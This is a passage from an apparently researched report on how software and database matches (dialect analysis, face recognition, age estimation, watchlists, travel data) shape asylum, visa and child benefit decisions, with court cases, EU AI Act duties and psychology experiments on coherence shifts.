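Verfassungsblog also reports that BAMF could not say how much weight officials give the results, and that it gives them no specific training on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. No court cases about the software were pending in June 2026. An applicant can dispute the result at the interview, but would struggle to show a court how the program reached it or how much it influenced the decision.

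### Canadian refugees matched with Kenyan students

In Canada, people have lost refugee status because of photographs. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh won protection in 2017 and 2018 as Somalis who feared the militant group Al-Shabaab. Neither had Somali identity documents, so the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides such claims, relied on a witness who had met Barre in Somalia, on organisations that had checked the women's backgrounds, and on what the two knew about their clans. It accepted Hosh's claim partly because she and Barre, who said they had been classmates, described each other's homes and families consistently.

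In October 2020 the government applied to cancel both women's status. It submitted photographs of two Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits shortly before the refugee claims, and argued that the refugees and the students were the same people. A new panel of the tribunal agreed, citing "great similarities" between the pictures. The panel also relied on notes suggesting that the students had never attended classes, and on border records that did not confirm the refugees' account of their arrival.

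The panel then decided that the women had misrepresented such fundamental facts that their entire accounts were in doubt, which left no evidence that could justify protection. A wrong match for one woman could also have harmed the other's case. If the panel had wrongly matched only Barre, Hosh would still have lost Barre's testimony as a classmate, which helped to establish Hosh's identity.

The women suspected that the border agency had found the photographs with Clearview AI, a face recognition program that searches images collected from the internet. The government replied that nothing indicated this, but it refused to disclose how investigators had made the comparison, claiming that the Privacy Act protected their methods. The panel accepted this. It reasoned that the agency would certainly not have used Clearview because the company had stopped serving Canada in July 2020, although the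 photographs dated from 2016 and 2017.

In *Barre v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Avvy Go of the Federal Court overturned the decision. The panel had cited a section of the Privacy Act that concerns federal police working for a province or municipality, and the government conceded that it did not apply. Go also found it curious that the government invoked privacy when the only personal information it had disclosed was about the Kenyan students. She contrasted the case with two earlier ones in which the government had explained how it compared the photographs. In one, a senior analyst at the border agency had made the comparison.

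Go gave further reasons for sending the case back. The panel had called Barre's nose, mouth and eyes the same as the student's, but it could not compare the hair and ears, which were covered in one picture. It did not explain which similarities were common among ethnic Somalis. It also ignored an email in which one student deferred her studies, and official reviews, which continued until 2020, of whether the other student was complying with her permit. Go ordered a different panel to decide the case again, but refused to declare that the women were Somali. Because the students might be other people, she also sealed their details.

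The judgment did not establish whether anyone had used face recognition. Christian, in *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System*, writes that Go accepted its use as a fact, but Go wrote only that software, if used, might make the match less reliable. The women had cited a study of programs that classify people by gender, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study supports a general concern about bias but does not give the chance of a false match between two photographs.

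Christian also describes a case in which Ontario's transport ministry did use face recognition. The ministry matched the driving licence photo of a refugee from Cameroon with another woman's face and passed the match to the immigration department. The tribunal cancelled her status and refused to make a ministry official testify about the method. The border agency later told Christian that it does not use face recognition in immigration enforcement.

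Face recognition matches are sometimes correct. Lambie (2026) reports in *Immigrant who came to Canada using a false identity wins another shot* that a match at a public insurer in British Columbia exposed a Bangladeshi man who had made an earlier refugee claim under a false identity.

### Why it matters how investigators found the photographs

How two photographs were chosen for comparison affects how much their resemblance proves, although several tribunal panels have reasoned that the search method is irrelevant because they look at the photographs and decide for themselves. Suppose one unrelated person in 10,000 looks enough like a particular refugee to convince a panel. If a tip leads an investigator to compare the refugee with one student, the risk of a chance resemblance is 1 in 10,000. If the investigator searches 50,000 photographs, about five strangers should look convincing.

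A face search compares many photographs, and the panel sees only the closest match. The panel's own impression that the faces are alike is then weak confirmation, because the search selected the photograph for that likeness. Treating the search result and the panel's impression as separate reasons would count the same likeness twice. The same problem arises when an official looks through the photographs by hand, so an assurance that no software was involved does not solve it.

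Other evidence can make a photo match more plausible. A student's disappearance just before a refugee claim does this, unless investigators searched only among students who had disappeared. In the Federal Court's *Said v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2025), the woman had told her husband in text messages that she was Kenyan, and the same Toronto address appeared in the student's application and the refugee claim. She lost, and the government's case would have been strong even with a much weaker photograph.

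### Later Canadian rulings

Federal Court decisions since *Barre* have not been consistent. In *Abdulle v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the applicant argued that the government must have used Clearview, and lost. She had never asked the tribunal to order disclosure, and the judge considered her argument speculation. The applicant in *Hassan v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2023) also lost. Her lawyer had conceded that there was no evidence of face recognition, and the panel had explained in detail how it compared the photographs, noting a small scar on the same cheek in both sets. The court repeated that a panel may decide identity from photographs alone.

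Two refugees named Ali then received conflicting rulings on disclosure. In March 2024, in *Ali v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court found no unfairness in Muktar Ali's case because the government had stated clearly that it used no face recognition. In July, in a second Federal Court case also named *Ali v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), Justice Michael Battista decided that such an assurance was not enough for Abdiqani Ali. He held that refugees who face losing their status must be told both the source of the evidence and the method used to obtain it. Battista distinguished the March ruling because Brown had not directly addressed full disclosure. Neither ruling overrides the other, since both judges sit in the same court.

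Abdiqani Ali's case also shows how a match can displace evidence a tribunal has already accepted. A Somali organisation had tested his knowledge, a relative had written a letter, his mother had sworn a statement and his cousin had testified. The first panel believed him on the day of the hearing. The second panel cancelled his status without assessing any of this evidence. It also ignored his sworn statement that the Kenyan student had a scar above one eyebrow and he did not.

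Ali had even travelled to Kenya and obtained a government letter stating that his biometrics showed no trace of Kenyan citizenship. The panel rejected the letter partly because one official had written it and another had signed it. Battista contrasted this strictness with the panel's trust in the government's unexplained photographs. He also pointed out that if the match was valid, the earlier evidence could not be credible. Because the two conflict, the four pieces of accepted evidence should also have made the panel less sure of the match, just as the rest of the file counted against the program's result in the invented dialect case.

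Canadian law partly limits contamination. The tribunal must first decide whether the refugee misrepresented something important, and then whether enough of the original evidence remains to justify protection. Under a rule quoted in the Federal Court's *Siyad v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2026), the tribunal may set aside evidence tainted by the misrepresentation at this second step, but it may not reassess the other old evidence in light of new material. For example, a panel could not cancel someone's status because an old medical report now looked less convincing.

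This barrier does little in identity cases because almost all the evidence counts as tainted. In *Siyad*, the panel decided that a man claiming to be Somali had lived in Kenya, and so had misrepresented his whereabouts and all of his past persecution. It found that no credible evidence remained. His sister lost too, though she had admitted using a dead cousin's name, and the first panel had already been concerned about fraudulent documents. The court upheld both decisions in January 2026. The reasoning holds if the match was right, but the second step could not have corrected a wrong match because new evidence is not allowed there. A refugee also loses protected status as soon as the tribunal cancels it, even if a court challenge is under way.

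### Facial age estimation in Britain

Britain plans to use software that estimates age from facial photographs when officials doubt that an asylum seeker is a child. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), the software was not in operational use in May 2026. The department was testing it throughout the year and intended to introduce it at the border in 2027. Even the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years for people aged around 16 to 18.

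This is an average, so some errors are much larger. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software would place about 37% of people aged exactly 17 above 18. Requiring an estimate above 20 before treating someone as an adult would reduce this to about 17%, and requiring one above 25 to less than 1%. But a threshold of 25 would classify about five in six 22-year-olds as children. Newswav's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* describes the same trade-off in an internal Home Office report, which warned that a threshold of 25 would let through a "large" number of adults.

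WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained that report, which covered tests of seven systems. AI Directory, summarising their investigation, gives an average error of 4.6 years for female Sub-Saharan Africans and says the best system regularly mistook children for adults. If errors of that size followed the same bell curve, a system would place about 8% of 17-year-olds above 25.

At present, officers treat a person as an adult only if two of them independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone significantly over 18. Otherwise they treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority. The Home Office says the AI age estimate will let officers test their judgment and will not replace it. But if both officers see the same estimate before making their judgments, those judgments are no longer independent. The guide does not specify when each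 officer will see it.

It also leaves open what a finding of false age should mean for the rest of the asylum claim. Under the credibility rules described earlier, a caseworker could treat it as a lie about a basic fact and trust the applicant less on everything else. The finding could also make other parts of the account look wrong. A boy who says soldiers took him from school at 14 will seem to have the wrong dates if officials have added three years to his age. A caseworker might also expect an adult's level of detail from him. The guide mentions people who do not know their true age, and children who claim to be adults so that officials will not separate them from friends. So even if an estimate correctly shows that someone gave the wrong age, it does not prove that they meant to deceive.

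### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes tools as high-risk if they help authorities examine asylum claims, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. The German dialect software appears to qualify, though BAMF might argue that the software performs only a preparatory task, which the Act can exempt. The Act does not apply to British or Canadian authorities, so it would not cover the Home Office tools that summarise interviews.

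Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate for their purpose throughout their lifetime. It sets no minimum percentage, but providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. BAMF would probably have to train its staff better to comply.

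These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July, less than a week before that deadline. The law moved the date for asylum tools to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing all three articles. Systems already in use may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. This could matter for software that Germany introduced in 2017.

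None of these duties requires an authority to trace how a tool's error affected the rest of a case. Human oversight concerns how an official interprets and uses the output. If a system turns out to be defective, Article 20 requires its provider to correct, disable or withdraw it and inform the authorities that use it. The article does not require those authorities to identify the affected applicants, reconsider documents that officials doubted because of the result, or repeat interviews.

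Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask for an explanation of the system's role. The explanation might reveal a faulty dialect result that the refusal letter never mentioned. But an asylum office that treats the result as only an indication could reply that it based the decision on the applicant's interview answers.

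## Database matches in security vetting and benefit fraud checks

A database match can keep someone off a plane or stop a family's benefit before anyone has questioned them, whereas a dialect or face result usually goes to an official who still has to interview the person or hold a hearing. Even when the computer finds the right person's entry, the entry may be wrong or officials may misunderstand it.

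### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect and Stanford doctoral student, for the government's terrorist watchlists. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced what happened to her in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), written after a five-day trial.

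The form listed six databases, and Kelley was supposed to tick the ones that Ibrahim should not be in. He instead ticked the four he wanted her in and left the other two blank, including the no-fly list. Alsup compared the mistake to a surgeon amputating the wrong digit.

A person therefore made the first error, with no AI involved, and computers then spread it. The form's contents went into the Terrorist Screening Database, a central list set up after the September 11 attacks, and the database exported Ibrahim's name to the no-fly list and a border inspection system.

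On 2 January 2005 she arrived at San Francisco airport with her fourteen-year-old daughter, on her way to present her research at a conference in Hawaii. She needed a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Airline staff found her name on the no-fly list, so they had to refuse her boarding. They called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. At about the same time, the Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the central database, decided that she should never have been on the no-fly list and took her off it. She flew the next day, with a boarding pass marked for extra screening.

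The trial never established why Kelley wanted to list her at all. The government conceded that she was not a threat to national security. In a later ruling on her lawyers' fees, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2019) wrote that it still did not know how she had first come to the FBI's attention.

### Why the correction did not restore her visa

The day after the arrest, a State Department official emailed a colleague about a stack of student and other visas waiting to be revoked, including Ibrahim's. The cases came from the FBI file through which Kelley had nominated her, and the official wrote that they contained "virtually no derogatory information". The office had no time to telephone each agent to find out why the FBI was interested, so it decided to treat the opening of an investigation as enough of a sign that the person might be ineligible.

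The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. When the embassy in Kuala Lumpur asked about it, an official said the plan was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. Ibrahim learned of the revocation in March, when the airline turned her away as she tried to fly back to Stanford to finish her doctorate and see an adviser who was very ill. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, she had still not been allowed to return fourteen years later.

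The findings do not quite support the conclusion that the wrong ticks cost her the visa. The revocation was based on the existence of an FBI investigation, and Kelley had meant to put her on the State Department's own lookout database, among other lists. She might have lost the visa even if he had filled in the form properly. The correction did not help her because it removed her from the no-fly list but left in place the investigation and what the visa office had inferred from it.

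The revocation led the State Department to add a note to its lookout database, for officials handling any future application, that Ibrahim might be inadmissible under the terrorism section of immigration law. In February 2006 a government agent asked for her removal from every watchlist because the case had closed and she had no link to terrorism. She came off the central database that September. But her visa remained revoked, because a person whose visa is revoked must apply for a new one, and she did not apply until 2009.

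Another problem was that correcting the central database did not automatically remove information it had already exported to other agencies. Alsup wrote that such information can spread "like a bad credit report that will never go away", but he found only reason to suspect, not proof, that Kelley's error had survived somewhere. The trial record contains no explanation for the later changes to Ibrahim's listings. Around the time she came off the extra-screening list in December 2005, someone added her to the lists that the United States shares with Canada and Australia. She was back in the central database in March 2007 and out again in May.

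When she applied for a visa in 2009 to attend her own court case, the consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form. The government refused her again in 2013. Alsup read the classified information behind both refusals and found that it was different from the 2004 error and, if accurate, justified them. He also pointed out that the terrorism section covers some people who pose no threat themselves, such as the spouses and children of certain inadmissible people. The later refusals are therefore not evidence that Kelley's error on the form simply carried forward. Nobody outside the government can check whether her earlier listing led anyone to collect the new information or to read it more suspiciously.

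Alsup ordered the agencies to search their databases, including ten he named, and either delete the 2004 entries or add a correction in the same paragraph. Officials had to swear that they had done so. They also had to tell Ibrahim that she was not on the no-fly list and let her apply for a waiver of the visa refusal. Alsup could not order the government to give her a visa.

During the trial, the same system delayed one of her witnesses, her eldest daughter. The daughter was an American citizen, but the central database listed her in a category for people who might be inadmissible, which cannot apply to citizens. Border officials worked out within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen. They still sent the airline an email headed "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST", asking it to call them when she checked in, and she missed the flight. They corrected her record the next day.

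### Child benefit and the missing return flight

The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began to stop child benefit payments in August 2025. The error came from how officials interpreted an incomplete travel record, not from mistyped data.

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad generally lose it, but some never report the move, and HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these people. The Home Office compared claimants' names with passenger details that airlines send before a flight, and sent HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

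If a family flew from Belfast to Spain, came home through Dublin and drove across the border, the data would show a departure and no return. The same could happen to anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Airlines sent the details before departure, so people who cancelled a trip at the last minute could also appear to have left and not returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence without further enquiries.

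HMRC had taken this into account in a pilot in 2024. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked its payroll records for signs that the person was still working in Britain. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It decided the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office search also covered the previous five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after it had started. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the parent's supposed emigration.

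By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. The results below are from April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

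In the rollout, 14,156 families, or 59%, turned out to be eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been entitled to the money. But once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and used a looser payroll check than in the pilot, so some ineligible people probably passed the checks.

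A match still gave HMRC a strong reason to ask questions, but matches were wrong too often to prove that a claimant was ineligible. HMRC had drawn the pilot's 200,000 claimants at random, and only about 1% of them were both matched and found ineligible. Among the matches it investigated, 54% were found ineligible. HMRC nevertheless took the high rate of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately.

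HMRC did not formally accuse these families of fraud, so an authority's usual duty to prove fraud did not protect them. It stopped their payments and gave them a month to prove that they lived in Britain. They had to supply return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page form with 73 questions. Someone who had cancelled a trip could not produce a return ticket. In thousands of cases, HMRC already had payroll records that would have shown whether the family lived in Britain.

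*HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the affair as an AI failure, but the monitor's explanation is marked as AI-generated. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions and that its staff carried out every suspension. The auditors describe ordinary data matching. But human involvement offered little protection, because staff without the payroll check had little to weigh against the travel record.

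HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and brought back a simpler payroll check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments by the middle of November. It apologised, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. When it resumed enquiries in March 2026, it gave families a month to reply before suspending any payments, as The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* had reported. It also put the payroll check first, added ferry and rail journeys, excluded trips from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. At first it opened only 50 new cases a week.

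Withdrawing the finding worked much better here than in Ibrahim's case. HMRC could backdate the payments, and the only question in dispute was whether the family lived in Britain, so officials had less other evidence to misread. Families who went without the money for weeks still suffered hardship.

### What is known about AI in American visa checks

The best-documented American screening in 2025 was another database search, in which the Department of Homeland Security compared the records of about 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI crime database in March. The American Institute of Physics reports that this produced about 16,000 hits, of which officials discarded some 60% as false matches, leaving about 6,400. Even a correct match could reveal little about a student, because the database includes dropped charges, missing persons and victims of crime. One matched student, Patel, had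 faced a reckless driving charge in 2018 that prosecutors later dropped, according to *US government has a new policy for terminating international students' legal status*.

ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, then ended the records of nearly 5,000 students in the system that tracks their visa compliance. Bloomberg Tax reports that a team of between 10 and 20 people had run the names. WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* recounts that Andre Watson, a senior official, told a judge that staff had reviewed each case and that ending a record was only a "red flag" for universities to look into. The students, however, received notices that they would have to leave the country, as if their cases had already been decided.

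Many students sued, and Reason quotes a federal judge in California who wrote that the overwhelming majority of courts had found such students likely to win. In April, ICE restored the records and promised not to change them again solely because of the same database result, according to a government email quoted by Good Morning America. But the State Department controls visas separately, so a student could get the record back and still have no valid visa. The department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, most of them after what it called encounters with law enforcement. According to AIP, the department has not disclosed whether simple database matches still lead to such decisions.

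Much less is known about the use of AI. In March 2025 Axios reported, citing senior State Department officials, that the government was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Software would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders to find people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. FlowingData (2025) and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project both repeat that report, so they do not confirm it independently. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* says only that the government "reportedly" ended thousands of student visas under the programme.

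In December 2025 the State Department extended its stricter social media checks to applicants for H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, and to their families. The rules, which already covered students, require applicants to disclose five years of social media history and make all their posts public (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). They do not show how much of the reading is done by software.

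Nobody seems to have published what the software counts as support, how often it is wrong, or whether a reviewer sees the whole conversation or only a flagged post. What the reviewer sees could decide a case, because someone who quotes a Hamas statement to condemn it may look like a supporter if only the quotation is visible. It is also unclear whether people who lose a visa find out that software flagged them.

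Several unions have sued to stop the programme. They allege that AI-assisted reviews threaten visa holders over what they post (The Verge Today, *Eff catch and revoke visa social media surveillance lawsuit*). Two court rulings on related policies did not test the software's accuracy. In June 2025 an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the disclosure rule because the film organisations that brought it lacked standing, meaning a sufficient legal stake in the outcome (Bloomberg Law, *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers*, 2025). In July 2026 a district court temporarily blocked a policy of refusing or revoking visas because of people's work in areas such as content moderation. The social media checks continue, according to the law firm Fragomen.

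A wrong flag could have effects beyond the visa. When Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student, challenged the ending of her student record, the U.S. government (2025) argued that ICE had acted rationally because the State Department had already revoked her visa and she faced deportation proceedings. It added that the Privacy Act barred her from seeking a change to the record. Her case is not known to have involved AI. But by the same reasoning, if a mistaken flag led to a visa revocation, it would also support ending the student record, and the student might have no way to correct that record.

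### Secrecy and how long an error lasts

People can rebut a finding only if they know roughly what it is. HMRC wrote to the families who lost child benefit to tell them that payment had stopped and to ask for proof of residence. The families telephoned, wrote to their MPs and went to the newspapers. By mid-October HMRC knew something was wrong, and it changed the process within two to four weeks.

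Students in the United States had less information, because their notices mentioned a criminal record without identifying it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. One student, Bushireddy, could only guess that the record was a shoplifting charge that a court had dismissed two years earlier, so she could hardly explain or correct it.

Ibrahim was told the least. The government does not notify people when it puts them on a watchlist. She asked for a review in March 2005, and a year later the Transportation Security Administration answered that it had modified her records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted". It did not tell her whether there had been an error or whether she was still on any list. The unit that now handles such requests relies on existing records and does no new fieldwork, so it may not notice that a record was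 wrong from the start.

Even Kelley did not learn of his mistake until September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, almost nine years after he filled in the form. By then the government had objected or refused to answer more than two hundred times during the questioning of witnesses, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

Secrecy explains only part of the difference in time. HMRC's mistake was also hard to miss because it affected thousands of families at once, and tax officials had no intelligence sources to protect. The government took Ibrahim off the no-fly list at about the time of her arrest, despite the secrecy. But secrecy prevented outsiders from checking whether that correction had reached the other lists, or what the visa office had relied on.

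KQED reported that the government argued for secrecy because revealing in open court how Ibrahim got onto the list, and whether she was still on it, could harm national security. Alsup accepted much of this, agreeing that warning everyone on a watchlist would help terrorists plan attacks and comparing the lists to secret investigations of organised crime. But he held that once a listing has caused concrete harm, a court can decide what process the person is due. Because the government admitted that Ibrahim's no-fly listing was a mistake, she was entitled to have it corrected and to know that she was no longer on that list. The government had been keeping a badly completed form secret, and disclosing it revealed no useful method or source.

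The argument is strongest when the finding would identify its source, for example if only one informant could have known about a meeting. It is much weaker for a travel record or a dismissed charge, since an agency can tell someone the date of a flight or the name of an offence without explaining how its search works. Alsup did not have to decide what the government owes someone whose listing was based on real intelligence. In a footnote, he suggested the government might offer a general summary, or agents might interview the person about the points of concern without revealing the details, though he acknowledged that in some cases even this could disclose too much.

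## Experiments on how one fact changes people's reading of the rest

The American government took Rahinah Ibrahim off the no-fly list at about the time of her arrest, but nobody outside the government can tell whether mistakenly listing her affected how officials later read her file. Case records rarely show whether an error had this kind of effect, but researchers can test for it in an experiment by asking people to rate each piece of evidence on its own and then again as part of a case.

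### A close case that left people confident

In the best-known experiments of this kind, the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon gave students in Los Angeles an invented libel case (*Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, 1999). An investor named Smith posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an internet bulletin board. Quest went bankrupt and sued him.

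The two sides disagreed on six points. Three were about what had happened: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether Smith acted out of spite. The fourth was whether he had broken a company rule requiring him to notify management first. The last two were general questions about whether society should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not cover.

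Before the students heard of Quest, they used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate statements that raised the same six points but involved unrelated people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the six points again.

Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. This near-even split suggests the case was hard, yet 75% of the students chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. Their opinions on the six points had also shifted to match their verdicts. Holyoak and Simon calculated 21 correlations, between each pair of points and between each point and the verdict. Only two were reliably positive before the students read the case, but 20 were afterwards. At first, students who likened the internet to a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more inclined to also liken it to a telephone system. By the end, students who accepted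 one comparison tended to reject the other.

This re-rating is a coherence shift. The table gives the average ratings in all three of Holyoak and Simon's experiments. Positive numbers favour Quest.

| Experiment and group | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First: found for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| First: found for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Second: found for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
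| Second: found for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |
| Third: read that Smith had a bad record | −0.27 | 0.93 |
| Third: read that Smith had a good record | 0.01 | −0.71 |

Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the students were just defending a verdict they had already announced. They told half of the 48 students to wait to give a verdict until another judge had ruled in a related case, and meanwhile asked them for a preliminary leaning and a set of ratings. The ratings had already shifted before the verdict and hardly changed after it.

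The first experiment provides weaker evidence about what caused the shift, because Holyoak and Simon grouped students by the verdict they chose, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Students who later found for Quest already favored regulating the internet much more strongly. The main analysis also left out six students whose final verdict contradicted their leaning.

### One fact about the defendant

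The third experiment dealt with this problem by changing a single fact. Sixty-four students read the Quest case. Half learned that Smith had a history of constructively criticizing companies he invested in, and half that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Quest won 78% of the verdicts when Smith had the bad record and 28% when he had the good one.

Smith's record bears directly on whether he acted out of spite, so it was bound to affect that rating. Students who read about the bad record were also more inclined to think that the message was unfounded, that it had caused the bankruptcy and that Smith had broken the company rule. Their views on internet regulation and on the newspaper comparison moved in the same direction, but by amounts that chance could explain.

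This pattern makes the experiment less conclusive about contamination. A man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted an unfounded message, so some of the shift on that point is sound reasoning. Similarly, a proven lie about a travel route may count a little against the rest of an asylum claim. But Smith's character has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, and the evidence for a shift on that question is weak.

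Holyoak and Simon considered this objection. They compared statistical models in which Smith's record affected the other points only through the verdict with models in which it directly damaged his credibility on several points. The credibility models fitted the data worse. But the comparison used only 64 people. Also, the preferred model fitted well only after they added a link between two of the points, and none of the credibility models included that link.

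The students then decided a second case, about how large a bonus an internet company owed its staff. It had nothing to do with Smith, but one of its two disputed questions was again whether an internet business is more like a newspaper or a telephone company. The other was whether the staff or a new computer system deserved credit for the profits. Smith's record had a detectable effect even on the question of credit, six inferences away. The effect passed from his record to his motive, then to the first verdict, the newspaper comparison, the same comparison in the second case, the second verdict and the question of credit.

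The effect at the end of this chain was tiny. A change of one standard deviation in the information about Smith moved the rating of credit by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations. The verdicts in the second case did not differ significantly between the two groups. Wrongly disbelieving one applicant may affect how an official judges the next, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect.

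The students also misremembered their own earlier opinions. At the end of the session, Holyoak and Simon asked them to reproduce the ratings they had given at the start, stressing that these should not be their current views. Students who had found for Smith recalled an average of −0.81, but their actual average had been −0.34. Those who had found for Quest erred in the other direction. In an earlier experiment with 19 students and sessions a week apart, a similar difference fell just short of statistical significance.

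That matters when someone withdraws a machine finding. An official who wants to restore a medical report's original weight has to know what that weight was. If the official's memory of the report has shifted to fit the conclusion, they may sincerely believe that it never seemed very strong.

### How evidence and conclusion hold each other up

Holyoak and Simon explain these results with a network in which every claim is a unit with a level of activation, roughly how strongly the person accepts it. Claims that support each other have positive links, and claims that conflict have negative ones. In each cycle of the calculation, a unit gains or loses activation according to its neighbours:

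input to a unit = the sum, over its neighbours, of (strength of the link × the neighbour's activation)

Activation also decays slightly in every cycle. The levels eventually stop changing, usually with one set of mutually supporting claims strongly active and its rivals suppressed. Psychologists call this constraint satisfaction because the network settles into the state that best satisfies all the links together.

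The links work in both directions. "Smith acted out of spite" raises the activation of "Quest should win", which in turn raises the activation of everything else on Quest's side, including "the internet is like a newspaper". By contrast, Bayes' rule, in the form used for the hypothetical dialect case, gives each item its own likelihood ratio, which the conclusion does not change.

Holyoak and Simon simulated one imaginary student, who began with weak opinions that favoured neither side overall, apart from a slightly stronger dislike of internet regulation. That small difference was enough to produce a verdict. They call the simulation a "sufficiency proof" because it shows that a network can produce the pattern they found, but not that human brains contain such a network. The result also depends on the network's links, which they chose themselves.

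Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace the idea to psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s who thought people prefer beliefs that fit together. They note that although people in their experiments tended to accept all of one side's arguments, a more complicated case might produce several clusters of beliefs that are each consistent internally but do not all agree with one another. An asylum file could easily be that complicated. For example, an official might firmly believe what an applicant says about her village but disbelieve what she says about the militia.

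In the model, a finding may keep affecting the other judgements in a case after it is withdrawn. Suppose a dialect result tips an official towards "she is lying", and the official then sees the membership card as a forgery and the cousin's letter as a favour. These doubts and the conclusion that she is lying now reinforce each other, and may continue to do so after the dialect result is removed. Holyoak and Simon did not test this, because they never removed a fact after the network or the students had settled.

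### Shifts in people who are not deciding anything

The Home Office describes its interview summaries as an aid to orientation, which suggests that a caseworker can read one without starting to decide. *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) gives some reason to doubt that reading and deciding are so separate. The researchers used the Quest case again, but asked some students only to memorise it. Others expected to pass the information on, or to receive more later. None of these students knew yet that they would have to give a verdict.

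Their ratings shifted anyway. In the experiment that compared the groups directly, the shift did not differ significantly from that of students who knew from the start that they would act as judge. Trying to understand conflicting claims seems to be enough to cause the shift. But these students read both sides' arguments in full, and a summary that leaves one side out might have a different effect.

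In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) recruited 334 people aged 18 to 69 through a website and gave them the case against a man accused of murdering a security guard. About 36% voted to convict. Those who convicted rated the individual items of evidence as more incriminating than they had before, and those who acquitted rated them as less so.

General beliefs shifted too, though less. For example, participants rated before and after the trial whether people who identify someone they have seen once or twice before are usually right, and their answers moved towards the view that supported their verdict. Such a shift could outlast a case, because an official who has come to think that membership cards are usually forged will bring that belief to the next file. Read and colleagues did not test how long the shift lasts. In a parallel study, where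 183 people predicted whether a couple would marry, participants' readings of the facts shifted but their general beliefs did not.

In the couple study, Read and colleagues also tested whether motivation helps. They told some participants that the task measured their social intelligence, hoping to make them think harder, but this made no difference to the size of the shift.

*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) reports five studies that used a complex legal case. Changing the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof changed how many people voted to convict, but participants still re-rated the evidence in the same pattern. A generous standard of proof can therefore protect an applicant from the consequences of a misread file without making officials read it more accurately.

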